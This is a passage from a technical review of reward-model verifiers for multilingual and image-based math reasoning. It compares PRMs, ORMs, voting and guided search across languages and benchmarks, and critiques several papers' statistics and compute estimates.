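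The limit of five probably reflects the fixed budget more than the languages themselves. When Yang and colleagues gave their generator another 1,000 translated problems with each new language, accuracy kept improving, but the gains shrank. The first added language raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Their fitted curve, 56.98 × X^0.02 for X languages, gives 57.8% for two languages and 59.4% for eight, so the next six together add about 1.6 points. They also found that translations of the same problems helped more than different problems in each language, and that the choice among Russian, Bengali, German and Chinese as the added language made only a modest difference. Verifiers may behave differently from generators because they only have to read a language, not learn to write in it.

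In the second mixing experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the share of English and divided the rest evenly among the other six languages. Going from no English to 1% improved accuracy noticeably, especially in unseen languages. Most of the gains came below 50% English. Accuracy declined slightly above that share, though it was still better at 70% than at 100%. The explanation is again the number of examples per language. Each of the other languages gets 8.3% of the data at 50% English and 5% at 70%.

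It's less obvious why 1% of English steps should make such a difference. Perhaps it's because only the English steps were not machine-translated, so even a few thousand of them give the verifier some reliably labelled examples. Testing this would require replacing them with steps that people wrote and labelled in another language.

Both mixing experiments used only Llama as the generator, and PRM-multi had its largest gains on seen languages with Llama. With Mistral, PRM-multi and PRM-cross perform almost equally, so the best mixture might be different, or the choice of mixture might not matter.

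### Outcome labels and cheaper training

Translated step labels are worth the trouble only if a PRM beats simpler methods. Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual ORM on the same seven languages and compared it and majority voting with PRM-multi, using 64 solutions per problem. These are the leads of PRM-multi in points, averaged over all 11 languages:

| Compared with | Mistral | Llama | DeepSeek |
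|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, MATH500 | +10.4 | +11.1 | +6.3 |
| Majority voting, MGSM | +8.9 | +8.8 | +4.7 |
| ORM, MATH500 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| ORM, MGSM | +0.6 | +6.7 | +1.0 |

PRM-multi easily beat voting, but so did the ORM in most cases. The two verifiers differed greatly only on MGSM with Llama, where the ORM beat voting by just 2.1 points, compared with 8.3 with Mistral. On MATH500 with Mistral, the ORM scored higher than the PRM in the unseen languages, 34.3% to 33.3%, although Wang and colleagues write that the PRM wins across all languages and generators.

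Step labels usually add little to outcome labels for choosing among finished solutions. This matters more in a multilingual setting than in English, because an outcome reward model (ORM) can learn from solutions that a model wrote directly in Thai or German. A program can label these solutions by their final answers, without having to align translated steps.

On MATH500 with Llama, PRM-multi's lead over PRM-cross and PRM-mono widened as the number of solutions to choose from rose from 2 to 64.

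They also trained the PRM with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of its matrices. They used corrections of rank 8. At that rank, the correction to a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million weights, is the product of a 4,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,000 matrix, which together have 64,000 weights. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than LoRA for both PRM-multi and PRM-cross, especially on MATH500, and PRM-multi still outperformed PRM-cross when both used LoRA.

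The comparison may be unfair to LoRA, which often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for both, while Rajaee and colleagues trained their LoRA verifier with a rate 20 times as high. Wang and colleagues also used a batch size of 64 for LoRA and 8 for full fine-tuning, so the LoRA verifiers received fewer than a fifth as many updates, even with three passes through the data instead of two.

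On Russian solutions, PRM-multi made a smaller share of its first mistakes within the first five steps than PRM-mono or PRM-cross did, and a slightly larger share later. Wang and colleagues suggest that PRM-multi may be less prone to letting errors propagate. However, a smaller share of early mistakes automatically means a larger share of later ones. A verifier's misjudgment of step 3 also doesn't change step 4 of a solution that is already complete. It could change later steps in guided search, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

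### Reinforcement learning with PRM-multi

A verifier can also help train the generator. Wang and colleagues trained the Llama generator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely while limiting how much each update changes the model. In one run, PRM-multi gave a reward after every step, while in another the ORM gave one reward at the end of the solution. They then tested the generator on MGSM using one answer per problem.

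| Accuracy on MGSM (%) | Before | After PPO with ORM | After PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 languages | 56.2 | 55.9 | 58.0 |
| Seven seen languages | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Four unseen languages | 42.1 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Swahili | 33.6 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Bengali | 45.2 | 41.2 | 40.4 |

The generator gained 1.9 points overall, improving by 3.5 in the seen languages and dropping by 1.0 in the unseen ones. All of that drop comes from Bengali, where the generator solved 12 fewer of the 250 problems. A change of that size in one language could be chance, and Bengali fell almost as much with the ORM, so step rewards are probably not the cause. Still, the average gain would be a poor guide for anyone planning to use the generator in Bengali.

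It is also unclear whether the verifier's languages contributed to the gains. The training problems came from MetaMathQA, an English dataset, and Wang and colleagues don't mention translating it. If they used it in English, PRM-multi scored only English steps, and Swahili improved because the generator transferred what it had learned in English. A third run with PRM-cross supplying the rewards would have shown whether a multilingual verifier was necessary.

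### Choosing among answers in different languages

Best-of-L, a method from Rajaee and colleagues, has the generator solve each problem once in each of eight languages, then keeps the solution that a multilingual ORM scores highest.

To train the ORM, Rajaee and colleagues used grade-school problems in English and Google Translate versions of them in Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Three models generated solutions, and a program labelled each one by its final answer. The training set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each language. Translation errors have a different effect here than they do on translated steps. If a problem is garbled, valid reasoning about the garbled version gives the "wrong" answer and is labelled incorrect. Rajaee and colleagues left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because the models were too weak in them, so the method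 remains untested in the languages where verifiers need the most help.

The table gives accuracy on MGSM with eight solutions per problem. In the first two columns, all eight solutions are in the same language. The last two columns use one solution in each language.

| Generator | ORM, average of eight languages | ORM, English only | Majority vote across languages | Best-of-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
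| Aya-Expanse-8B | 73.3 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 84.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 76.4 | 91.2 | 78.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 92.8 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| Phi-3-7B | 79.5 | 94.0 | 89.1 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.3 | 83.2 | 68.8 | 77.2 |

Best-of-L beats the within-language average by 6.9 to 13.3 points. Majority voting across the same languages scores 3.5 to 10.6 points lower than Best-of-L, so the ORM contributes a good part of the gain. On Thai problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the ORM reaches 72.4% when it chooses among eight Thai solutions and 92.4% when it chooses across languages.

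Much of that improvement comes from the better languages in the pool. Eight English solutions beat Best-of-L with all six generators, by 0.4 to 6.0 points, so someone with a Thai problem and a good translation of it might do best to work entirely in English. But some pools without English outperformed some pools with it, which shows that English isn't the only thing that helps.

With only a few solutions per problem, mixing languages beat using English alone. This is possible because a generator tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose its first English solution is wrong on 16 problems out of 100. A second English attempt will often misread the problem in the same way and might fix only 5. A German attempt could be less accurate overall but fail on different problems, and so fix 8. As the number of attempts grows, the English solutions become varied enough to cover most of the useful approaches,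 and Rajaee and colleagues suspect that the other languages then become redundant. The upper limits on accuracy fit this explanation. With eight attempts per problem, only two of the six generators produced at least one right answer on more problems in mixed languages than in English alone.

Other languages can help even without a trained verifier. Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers each in English, Japanese and Chinese, then chose among the answers in the target language, giving more weight to those that also appeared in the other two. Compared with a majority vote within each language, this raised average accuracy on MGSM from 77.6% to 86.7% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.7% to 89.5% with Qwen3-8B. The method uses 24 samples where the ordinary vote uses 8, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. But almost all the corrected answers had at least as much support in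 the other languages as in the target language, which suggests that agreement between languages also contributed.

A model can reach the right answer in another language through bad reasoning. Rajaee and colleagues illustrate how languages complement each other with a problem about a saleswoman who sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then 2 more, then half of the rest, and has 5 left. Llama-3.1-8B answered 7.335 in English and the correct 18 in Japanese. But in Japanese the model started by turning a third into 3/1 × 3 = 9, later took half of the 5 that remained, and calculated that 13.5 vacuum cleaners had been sold. It then rounded this down to 13 and added 5. An ORM trained on final answers learns to accept solutions like this one, whereas a PRM that worked in Japanese should reject it at the first step.

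## Why verifier gains shrink in weaker languages and on harder problems

A verifier may add little accuracy in a language because it judges solutions in that language badly, or because the generator gives it too few correct solutions to choose from. Both problems produce the same low best-of-N score, but only the first calls for a better verifier.

### One verifier, four generators

The table shows how a hypothetical verifier would filter 1,000 solutions from generators of different strength. The verifier passes 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the language or difficulty.

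| Correct among all solutions | Correct solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Correct among those passed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 768 | 8 | 99% | 3 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 30 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 21 |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 5.5 |

The verifier is equally good in every row. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, from 1:1 to 4:1 in the second row and from 1:49 to 4:49 in the last. In percentage points, the gain is largest when about a third of the solutions are correct, and it shrinks as that share approaches 0% or 100%.

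Best-of-N has the same limitation. If each attempt at a problem has a 50% chance of being right, eight attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight is 57%, and at 2% per attempt it is 15%.

Average accuracy can also be misleading. If a generator scores 50% by always solving half the problems and never solving the other half, a verifier can't raise that score by choosing among its answers.

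The cleanest way to separate the two causes is to give two verifiers the same solutions, which is how Wang and colleagues found that the English-trained verifier was weak on Swahili word problems. Another way is to report how often at least one of the N solutions is right. The largest multilingual study of verifiers does neither, so its results are harder to interpret.

### Fifty-five languages

Son and colleagues built a benchmark called MCLM (Multilingual Competition Level Math) from four sources. They sampled 100 problems from MATH500, dropped one because of a translation inconsistency, and added the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. They used GPT-4o to translate both sets, which cover 55 languages including English. The other two sets avoid machine translation. They consist of 27 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, with official translations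 in up to 38 languages, and problems from national and regional contests in 11 languages.

The generators were Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the two verifiers were models from the same family with 72 billion parameters each. The ORM chose the best of two, four or eight finished solutions. The PRM, from Zhang and colleagues, guided the search by keeping only the best candidate at each of a fixed number of steps.

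These are the average accuracies over all 55 languages, in percent. "Greedy" means the generator writes one solution, always picking the most likely next token.

| Method | 1.5B, MATH | 1.5B, AIME | 7B, MATH | 7B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no verifier | 46.0 | 16.4 | 69.3 | 20.1 |
| ORM, best of 2 | 50.0 | 17.6 | 71.0 | 21.2 |
| ORM, best of 4 | 53.5 | 18.9 | 73.4 | 23.8 |
| ORM, best of 8 | 56.3 | 20.1 | 74.6 | 25.8 |
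| PRM, 3 steps, 3 candidates | 48.9 | 15.3 | 64.2 | 17.3 |
| PRM, 4 steps, 5 candidates | 52.5 | 17.2 | 67.1 | 19.3 |
| PRM, 5 steps, 8 candidates | 53.5 | 16.0 | 68.5 | 22.0 |

With the smaller generator, choosing the best of eight adds 10.2 points on the MATH problems but only 3.8 on AIME. Son and colleagues suggest that the generators write too few good candidates for the verifier to find an improvement. The numbers fit that explanation reasonably well. Best-of-eight multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5 on MATH and 1.3 on AIME with the smaller generator, and by 1.3 and 1.4 with the larger one. This rough check treats all problems in a set as equally hard, but it gives no sign that the ORM judges AIME solutions much worse than MATH solutions.

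Verifier gains shrank on harder problems, but on problems of the same difficulty they were about as large in the lower-resource languages as in English. On the MATH problems with the smaller generator, best-of-eight raised accuracy by 9.1 points in English, 11.1 in Swahili, 9.1 in Telugu, 18.2 in Thai and 4.0 in Bengali. The average gain across the four lower-resource languages was 10.6 points. With the larger generator, their average gain was 3.3 points, compared with 3.0 in English. These results are encouraging for verifiers, although each score comes from only 99 problems.

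### The English lead on AIME

Son and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion, mainly from AIME. With the smaller generator, English accuracy rose from 16.7% with best-of-two to 36.7% with best-of-eight, while the average over all languages rose only from 17.6% to 20.1%.

On a test of 30 questions, one answer is worth 3.3 points. English rose 20 points by going from 5 right answers to 11. Greedy decoding, which uses no verifier, got 6, so the gain over it was 5 questions. Vietnamese and Slovenian each gained 6, and Dutch lost 4. A score of 20% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) = 0.073, or about 7 points, which is also roughly the standard deviation between languages in these results. Much of the apparent difference between languages could therefore be noise.

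The larger generator shows no special advantage for English. Its English accuracy went from 20.0% with greedy decoding to 26.7% with best-of-eight, and the average over all languages went from 20.1% to 25.8%. (The paper's text gives the final English figure as 36.7%, but its detailed results have 26.7%.)

The study's most quoted figure, an average gain of only 1.94 points outside English, comes from budget forcing, which extends a single model's reasoning and uses neither a PRM nor an ORM. Son and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, MR1-1.5B, on translated questions and solutions with the reasoning left in English. If the model stopped early, they appended "Wait..." so that it would continue, and if it was close to its token limit, they prompted it for a final answer. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens lifted the average AIME score from 22.48% to 24.42%,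 but that average includes English. Scores in English and Vietnamese doubled from 20% to 40%, and Dutch rose from 10.0% to 36.7%, while Czech fell from 40% to 20%.

### Did guided search get a fair test?

The ORM beat the PRM in all 12 comparisons in the table, by 1.0 to 6.8 points. But the two verifiers were used differently. The PRM guided a search that kept only one partial solution at a time, so a single wrong choice could ruin the result. Testing the PRM as a best-of-eight selector would have shown whether the verifier or the search caused the gap. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 comparison, a multilingual PRM usually matched or beat the ORM.

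The search may also have run out of tokens before completing a solution. Each step allowed 128 tokens, so three, four and five steps allowed 384, 512 and 640, whereas the average solution was 921 tokens long. Son and colleagues noticed that too few steps kept the generator from finishing.

The larger generator tends to write longer solutions, and its results are consistent with this suspicion. On the MATH problems, it did worse with guided search than with greedy decoding at all three budgets. In English, it solved 83 of the 99 problems on its own but only 73 with three guided steps. The smaller generator improved from 67 to 73 with three guided steps, so the same limit may apply to both generators.

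However, an experiment on 14 languages suggests that short budgets hurt the smaller generator less. With eight candidates per step, increasing the number of steps from three to nine raised its average on the MATH problems from 58.2% to 61.2%. Nine steps allow 1,152 tokens, enough for a typical solution. If the three-step limit of 384 tokens had cut off most solutions, raising it should have helped much more.

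Son and colleagues tried to give each method the same amount of computation. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations as

best-of-k: k × (2N_G × D + 4N_V)

guided search: S × c × (2N_G × 128 + 4N_V)

where N_G and N_V are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the verifier, D is the length of a solution in tokens, S is the number of steps and c the number of candidates per step. For the smaller generator, best-of-two costs 2 × (2 × 1.5 billion × 921 + 4 × 72 billion), or 6.10 trillion operations. Three steps with three candidates cost 6.05 trillion.

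The formula understates the verifier's compute because its term 4N_V doesn't depend on how much text the verifier reads. At the rate used for the generator, two operations per parameter per token, a 72-billion-parameter verifier needs about 133 trillion operations to read 921 tokens, but the formula allows 0.288 trillion. Best-of-two would then take about 271 trillion operations, 44 times the stated amount. Budget forcing uses no verifier, so its figure of about 6 trillion at 2,048 tokens is realistic. The finding that all three methods perform similarly at equal compute therefore doesn't hold. If the PRM could avoid rereading earlier steps, guided search took about 169 trillion operations, which is also less than best-of-two.

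The 14-language experiment also compared PRMs with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, but some of the published data are unreliable. Three of the twelve columns of results are exact copies of other columns, including two that appear under both PRMs. Two fair comparisons remain, with the same number of steps and similar estimated costs. The larger PRM scores 0.8 points higher with three steps and 1.7 points higher with nine.

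### Agreement between languages

A model that solves 50 of 100 problems in both German and Korean may be solving the same 50 or two quite different sets. To distinguish these cases, Son and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between several annotators. Each language counts as an annotator that marks every problem as solved or failed:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of language pairs that agree, averaged over problems, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the model solves exactly the same problems in every language, and 0 means the overlap is no better than chance.

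Suppose a model solves 5 of 10 problems in each of two languages and the outcomes match on 8 problems. Then P is 0.8, Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If the model solved 8 problems in each language and the outcomes still matched on 8 problems, Pₑ would rise to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and κ would fall to 0.38. κ can therefore fall because accuracy improved, even if the outcomes match as often as before.

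In the 14-language experiment, more computation for guided search raised mean accuracy, but kappa showed no clear trend, staying between 0.56 and 0.58 with the larger PRM and between 0.52 and 0.55 with the smaller one. Mean accuracy rose by only a few points, so the effect in the example above is too small to explain the lack of a trend in kappa.

Son and colleagues' results for 55 languages don't support their claim that extra computation often reduces consistency. On the MATH problems, best-of-eight raised consistency, measured by kappa, from 0.56 to 0.61 with the smaller generator and from 0.61 to 0.67 with the larger one. On AIME, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.63 with the smaller generator but rose from 0.51 to 0.57 with the larger. On the Olympiad problems with official translations, the largest guided search raised the smaller generator's accuracy from 12.2% to 17.3% and kappa from 0.24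 to 0.43, though this set has only 27 problems.

### Misunderstood questions and faulty logic

A verifier's task depends on how solutions go wrong. Many recent models translate a question into English early in their reasoning, continue in English and answer in the original language. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the accuracy gap between languages comes from that translation. They started the model's reasoning with a correct English version of the question and let the model continue.

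With the added text, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest level of *PolyMath* rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. In English, where the added text only restated the question, accuracy went from 96.5% to 95.2%, so repetition doesn't explain the gains. Taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response also changed very little. Kang and colleagues conclude that misunderstood questions cause most of the gap between languages.

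A step verifier has trouble with such errors. In the rectangle problem, a generator might misread *mraba* as "triangle" and divide the perimeter of 28 cm by 3. Every later step could be valid for a triangle. To detect the mistake, the verifier must interpret the Swahili question more accurately than the generator did, and training on English step labels doesn't improve its Swahili. If all eight solutions contain the same misreading, even a perfect verifier has no right answer to select.

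The obvious remedy is to give both models a good translation. Kang and colleagues trained a detector for misunderstood questions and translated only about 20% of the inputs. This raised average accuracy on the easy problems from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% achieved by translating everything. An English-trained verifier could use the same translations, since the steps it reads would often already be in English.

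Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, seem to contradict this. They sorted by hand all the errors that Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model, made on the translated AIME problems from MCLM in 11 languages. Most were mistakes of logic or calculation, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai.

The two studies measure different things, however. Kang and colleagues explain the gap between a language and the best-performing one, while Skorobogat and colleagues count every error, including those the model would have made in English. On the easiest problems in Swahili, Qwen3-4B failed 70.7% of the time, and a correct translation removed 83% of those failures. On the hardest of the three levels tested, it failed 71.2% of the time, but the translation removed only 30% of the failures. Most of the remaining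 failures were on problems that it couldn't reliably solve in English either.

This helps English-trained PRMs on hard problems, because their training data cover faulty deductions written in English, even if the question was in Thai. The generator is the limiting factor on these problems, as in the last two rows of the first table.

### Reasoning that does not support the answer

A solution can also reach an answer that its own steps don't justify. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for this in about 65,000 answers from six models in six languages. The questions tested general knowledge, mostly of history and politics. The researchers translated the reasoning into English, removed the final answer and had a language model infer which option the remaining text supported. The inferred option didn't match Qwen3-32B's answer in 2.2% of English cases and 9.8% of Korean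 ones.

Ovalle and colleagues relate the problem to script, because mismatches were roughly two to three times as common in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. But Ukrainian, written in Cyrillic, was often close to Spanish, and Korean was the worst in every model. The measurement is also weak, because the judging model agreed with the human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 checked cases. Its mistakes or errors in the translation back into English could account for many mismatches.

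If the pattern holds for mathematics, it strengthens the case for PRMs over ORMs in languages such as Korean, because a PRM could reject the step that states an answer the earlier steps don't support. The PRM would still need to compare that step with the earlier ones, since a sentence such as "so the area is 49 cm²" doesn't look wrong on its own.

### Does good reasoning look the same in every language?

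An English-trained PRM also relies on good steps having similar signs in other languages. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* tested 16 such signs in ten languages with four reasoning models. For each sign and language, the team fitted a logistic regression to see whether solutions that scored higher on that sign were more often correct.

Most features of the reasoning had the same relationship to accuracy in every language. Calculation steps tended to go with right answers, and expressions of confusion with wrong ones. But on grade-school problems, more self-checking went with higher accuracy in English and lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. On AIME problems, logical validity (whether each step follows from the steps it depends on) predicted success more strongly in English than in other languages, and in some languages it went with failure.

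A verifier that had learned from English solutions to score self-checking highly might therefore score incorrect Swahili solutions above correct ones. The result for validity is harder to believe, because invalid steps are unlikely to help in any language. A separate language model judged whether one step followed from another, and it may have done this badly in some languages. The AIME set also had only 60 problems.

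The team then chose among 32 solutions using one feature of the reasoning at a time. On AIME, choosing by the share of steps that contribute directly to the final answer beat random choice by up to 10%, while choosing by similarity in meaning to the English reasoning gave no significant gain. On grade-school problems, most features did about as well as random choice. These results suggest that a verifier should check what a step contributes rather than how closely it resembles the English reasoning.

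The language of the steps may matter more if models stop reasoning in English. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained pairs of 8-billion-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens per language. In each pair, one model reasoned in the language of the question and the other in English. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models that reasoned in the question's language scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than those that reasoned in English. On AIME, they scored 5.2 to 7.5 points lower in French, German, Spanish and Chinese, and 12.0 points lower in Swahili.

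Lasbordes and colleagues also found that training in different languages changed the network's middle layers similarly but its outer layers differently. When they replaced the French model's middle layers with those of the English model, it still reasoned in French and recovered most of the lost accuracy. If verifiers have a similar structure, that would help explain why English step labels work so well in French and German. It would also suggest that verifier errors in Swahili come more from misreading the text than from misjudging the logic.

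### How much of the gap is left

Several results from larger or newer models are more favourable than those of Son and colleagues. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) found that more computation improved mathematical reasoning in many languages, including low-resource ones, when the models had learned to reason at length in English. *When Life Gives You Samples* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) studied methods for sampling and selecting answers in many languages, and a model with 111 billion parameters improved by 9.0 with only five samples. Better generators give the selection method better answers to choose from. Yang and colleagues also narrowed their generator's gap between English and the other languages on MATH500, from 27.5 to 22.6 points, by training it on a second language.

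MCLM contains early evidence that the gap between languages can close. Without any verifier, OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, averaged 84.9% on the MATH problems over all 55 languages, with 83.8% in English and 86.9% in Swahili. On AIME it averaged 45.3%, compared with 36.7% in English. Its kappa on the MATH problems was 0.88, so it mostly solved the same problems in every language. *PolyMath*, which tested other strong 2025 models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, still found wide variation between languages.

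*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 43 languages on questions from the international PISA tests for 15-year-olds. At high reasoning effort, they averaged 95.7% and 96.6%, respectively. The lowest score in any language was 88.0%, for Claude in Greek. The benchmark had only 25 questions, 14 of them on reading comprehension, and didn't include Swahili, Bengali or Telugu.

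A verifier also adds little when generators are this accurate, because few errors remain. At 96% accuracy, the 80/20 verifier would add about three points in any language. It would help far more on problems that the generator solves some of the time, and in a low-resource language, a better translation of the question may be the easiest way to bring more problems into that range.

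## What a text-trained verifier can judge when the problem includes an image

A verifier that reads only text can't distinguish two problems that differ only in their diagrams. It can still check much of a solution to a visual problem, because the steps after the generator reads the figure are often ordinary algebra and arithmetic.

### Two circles, one question

> The figure shows a circle with its radius marked. What is the area of the circle?

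Suppose the marked radius is 2 cm in one version of the figure and 3 cm in another, and a solution begins "The radius is 2 cm." A text-only PRM receives the same words in both cases, so it must give the step the same score whether the step is correct or not. If the two figures are equally common, it will judge the step correctly half the time, whatever its training. If 70% of the figures showed 2 cm, it could reach 70% accuracy by always accepting the step.

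Let q be the probability that a step is correct given all the text the verifier sees. Accepting the step is right with probability q and rejecting it is right with probability 1 − q, so the best possible accuracy is the average of max(q, 1 − q) over all steps.

q is usually above one half because the generator has access to the figure. Suppose it reads the radius correctly 80% of the time, whether the figure shows 2 cm or 3 cm. When it writes "2 cm", the probability that the figure shows 2 cm is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and the same holds for "3 cm". The best text-only verifier therefore accepts every reading. It is 80% accurate on these steps but catches none of the misreadings, so its macro F1 is only 44.4. More text-only training wouldn't help, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the PRM scores every reading at 0.8.

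Best-of-N selection with a text-only PRM also loses information about the image, because the PRM scores each solution separately and doesn't account for how many agree. Suppose six of eight solutions read the radius as 2 cm, two read it as 3 cm, and all eight calculate correctly. The PRM can't determine from the text which radius is right, so best-of-N might select a 3 cm solution. Majority voting would always select the answer based on 2 cm.

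The limit applies only when the text doesn't settle whether the image was read correctly. If the question also stated that the circle fits inside a square with 5 cm sides, a text-only PRM could reject a radius of 3 cm, because the circle would be 6 cm across.

### Which steps it can still check

Suppose the figure shows a circle with a radius of 2 cm and the generator misreads it as 3 cm. If it writes that the area is 2π × 3 = 6π cm², a text-only PRM can reject the step, because 2πr gives the circumference. If it writes π × 3² = 9π cm², the step follows from the reading, and the PRM should approve it.

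The PRM's approval of 9π is a mistake if the labels record whether each step is true of the figure, but not if they record whether it follows from the earlier steps. The PRM can't check 9π against the figure, just as it couldn't check the radius. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used a language model to insert misreadings into correct solutions and mark every later step as wrong. A text-only PRM would do badly on such labels even if it judged every inference correctly.

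Some steps combine a claim about the image with reasoning that can be checked without it. For example, "AB is tangent to the circle at A, so it meets the radius OA at 90°" applies a theorem that a verifier can check from the text, but the drawing may be the only evidence that AB is a tangent.

Some recent systems give the two checks to different prompted models. In *VERDICT* (2026), one judge checks whether a step agrees with the image. Another judges the step's logic from only the question and the previous steps, and is instructed to lower the score of any step that needs an outside fact. Taken literally, this rule penalises even a correct reading from the image, such as "The radius is 2 cm", so the logic score is useful only alongside the visual one. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) divides the work similarly, but its logical judge also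 receives the image and treats the previous steps as correct.

### Text-only PRMs on visual problems

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Can Atomic Step Decomposition Enhance the Self-structured Reasoning of Multimodal Large Models?* They trained two vision-language models to write solutions in small steps, then added a beam search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the text-only PRM from Zhang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent without and then with the PRM.

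| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 57.1 / 58.4 | 29.2 / 32.1 |
| MathVerse | 31.5 / 33.5 | 14.4 / 14.6 |
| MathVision | 18.2 / 21.0 | 12.7 / 12.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 / 4.5 | 5.7 / 4.4 |

The stronger generator gained 1.3 to 2.8 points on the three visual mathematics benchmarks, while the weaker one had mixed results. These gains are small for the extra computation. On MathVista, the search used 735 tokens per problem, compared with 162 for a single solution, and the table has no baseline that uses as many tokens without a PRM.

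An earlier experiment in the same paper does include majority voting, which reached 39.0% on a sample of MathVerse problems with the EMOVA-8B generator. Best-of-N reached between 38.7% and 41.3%, depending on how the team combined the step scores, and beam search reached 45.3%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 problems, which would mean beam search solved 19 more than voting. The PRM was also a text model, but its training data combined 20,000 examples from PRM800K with written steps from visual problems. Its training therefore included the kind of solution it was judging, but no images.

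The early experiment also shows where the PRM helped. *MathVerse* (2024) presents each problem in several versions, which move information from the text into the diagram. The text-dominant version puts the most in words, and the vision-only version puts even the question inside the image. These are the gains from adding the PRM, in points:

| MathVerse version | EMOVA-8B | LLaVA-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
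| Text-dominant | +9.1 | +15.8 |
| Text-lite | +5.6 | +13.9 |
| Vision-intensive | +4.9 | +5.9 |
| Vision-dominant | +3.8 | +15.9 |
| Vision-only | +3.4 | +10.7 |

The EMOVA results are consistent with the information limit, with gains shrinking steadily as the image becomes more important. With LLaVA, however, the PRM helped as much on vision-dominant problems as on text-dominant ones. This may be because a weak generator makes so many reasoning errors that a text-only PRM can help on every version of the problems. On MathVista, the PRM raised accuracy on mathematical questions by 2.6 points with EMOVA and 4.3 with LLaVA, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by less than half a point.

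Xiang and colleagues also trained a PRM that reads images. They write that the text-only PRM worked better, and suggest that current PRMs may use visual information poorly. They give no scores for the image-reading PRM, so it is hard to tell whether the images were the problem. The text-only PRM had the advantage of starting from a specialised mathematics model, and better visual step labels might have changed the result.

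Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Multimodal Reasoning via Active Retrieval*, also used PRMs built on text models. They trained the PRMs first on PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and another text-only set, then on steps from visual problems. Their system retrieves relevant worked problems at each step, and the PRM chooses among candidate steps. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the generator, the full system scored 64.1% on MathVista. Its score fell to 61.0% without the PRM and to 61.9% without the step-by-step retrieval, only 0.7 points above majority voting (61.2%). They left a PRM that reads images to future work.

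Good results on a visual benchmark don't necessarily mean that a text-only verifier can handle images. *MathVerse* removed the diagrams from its text-dominant problems, and most of the models tested did better, including Qwen-VL-Max, which gained 5.1 points. In *MathSight* (2025), Qwen3-VL-235B also did better on university mathematics without the images. But a related language model with no visual processing scored only 24.2%, far lower than Qwen3-VL with or without images, so the text alone wasn't enough for every model.

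No one seems to have published a controlled comparison that trains a text-only PRM and an image-reading PRM on the same solutions, then tests them separately on perception errors and reasoning errors. The best-of-N experiments in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* compare its visual PRM with majority voting and an image-reading ORM, but not with a text-only PRM.

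### Describing the image in words

The simplest remedy is to have a vision-language model describe the figure and give the description to the text-only verifier. If the description includes "The figure shows a circle of radius 2 cm", the PRM can reject a solution that uses a radius of 3 cm.

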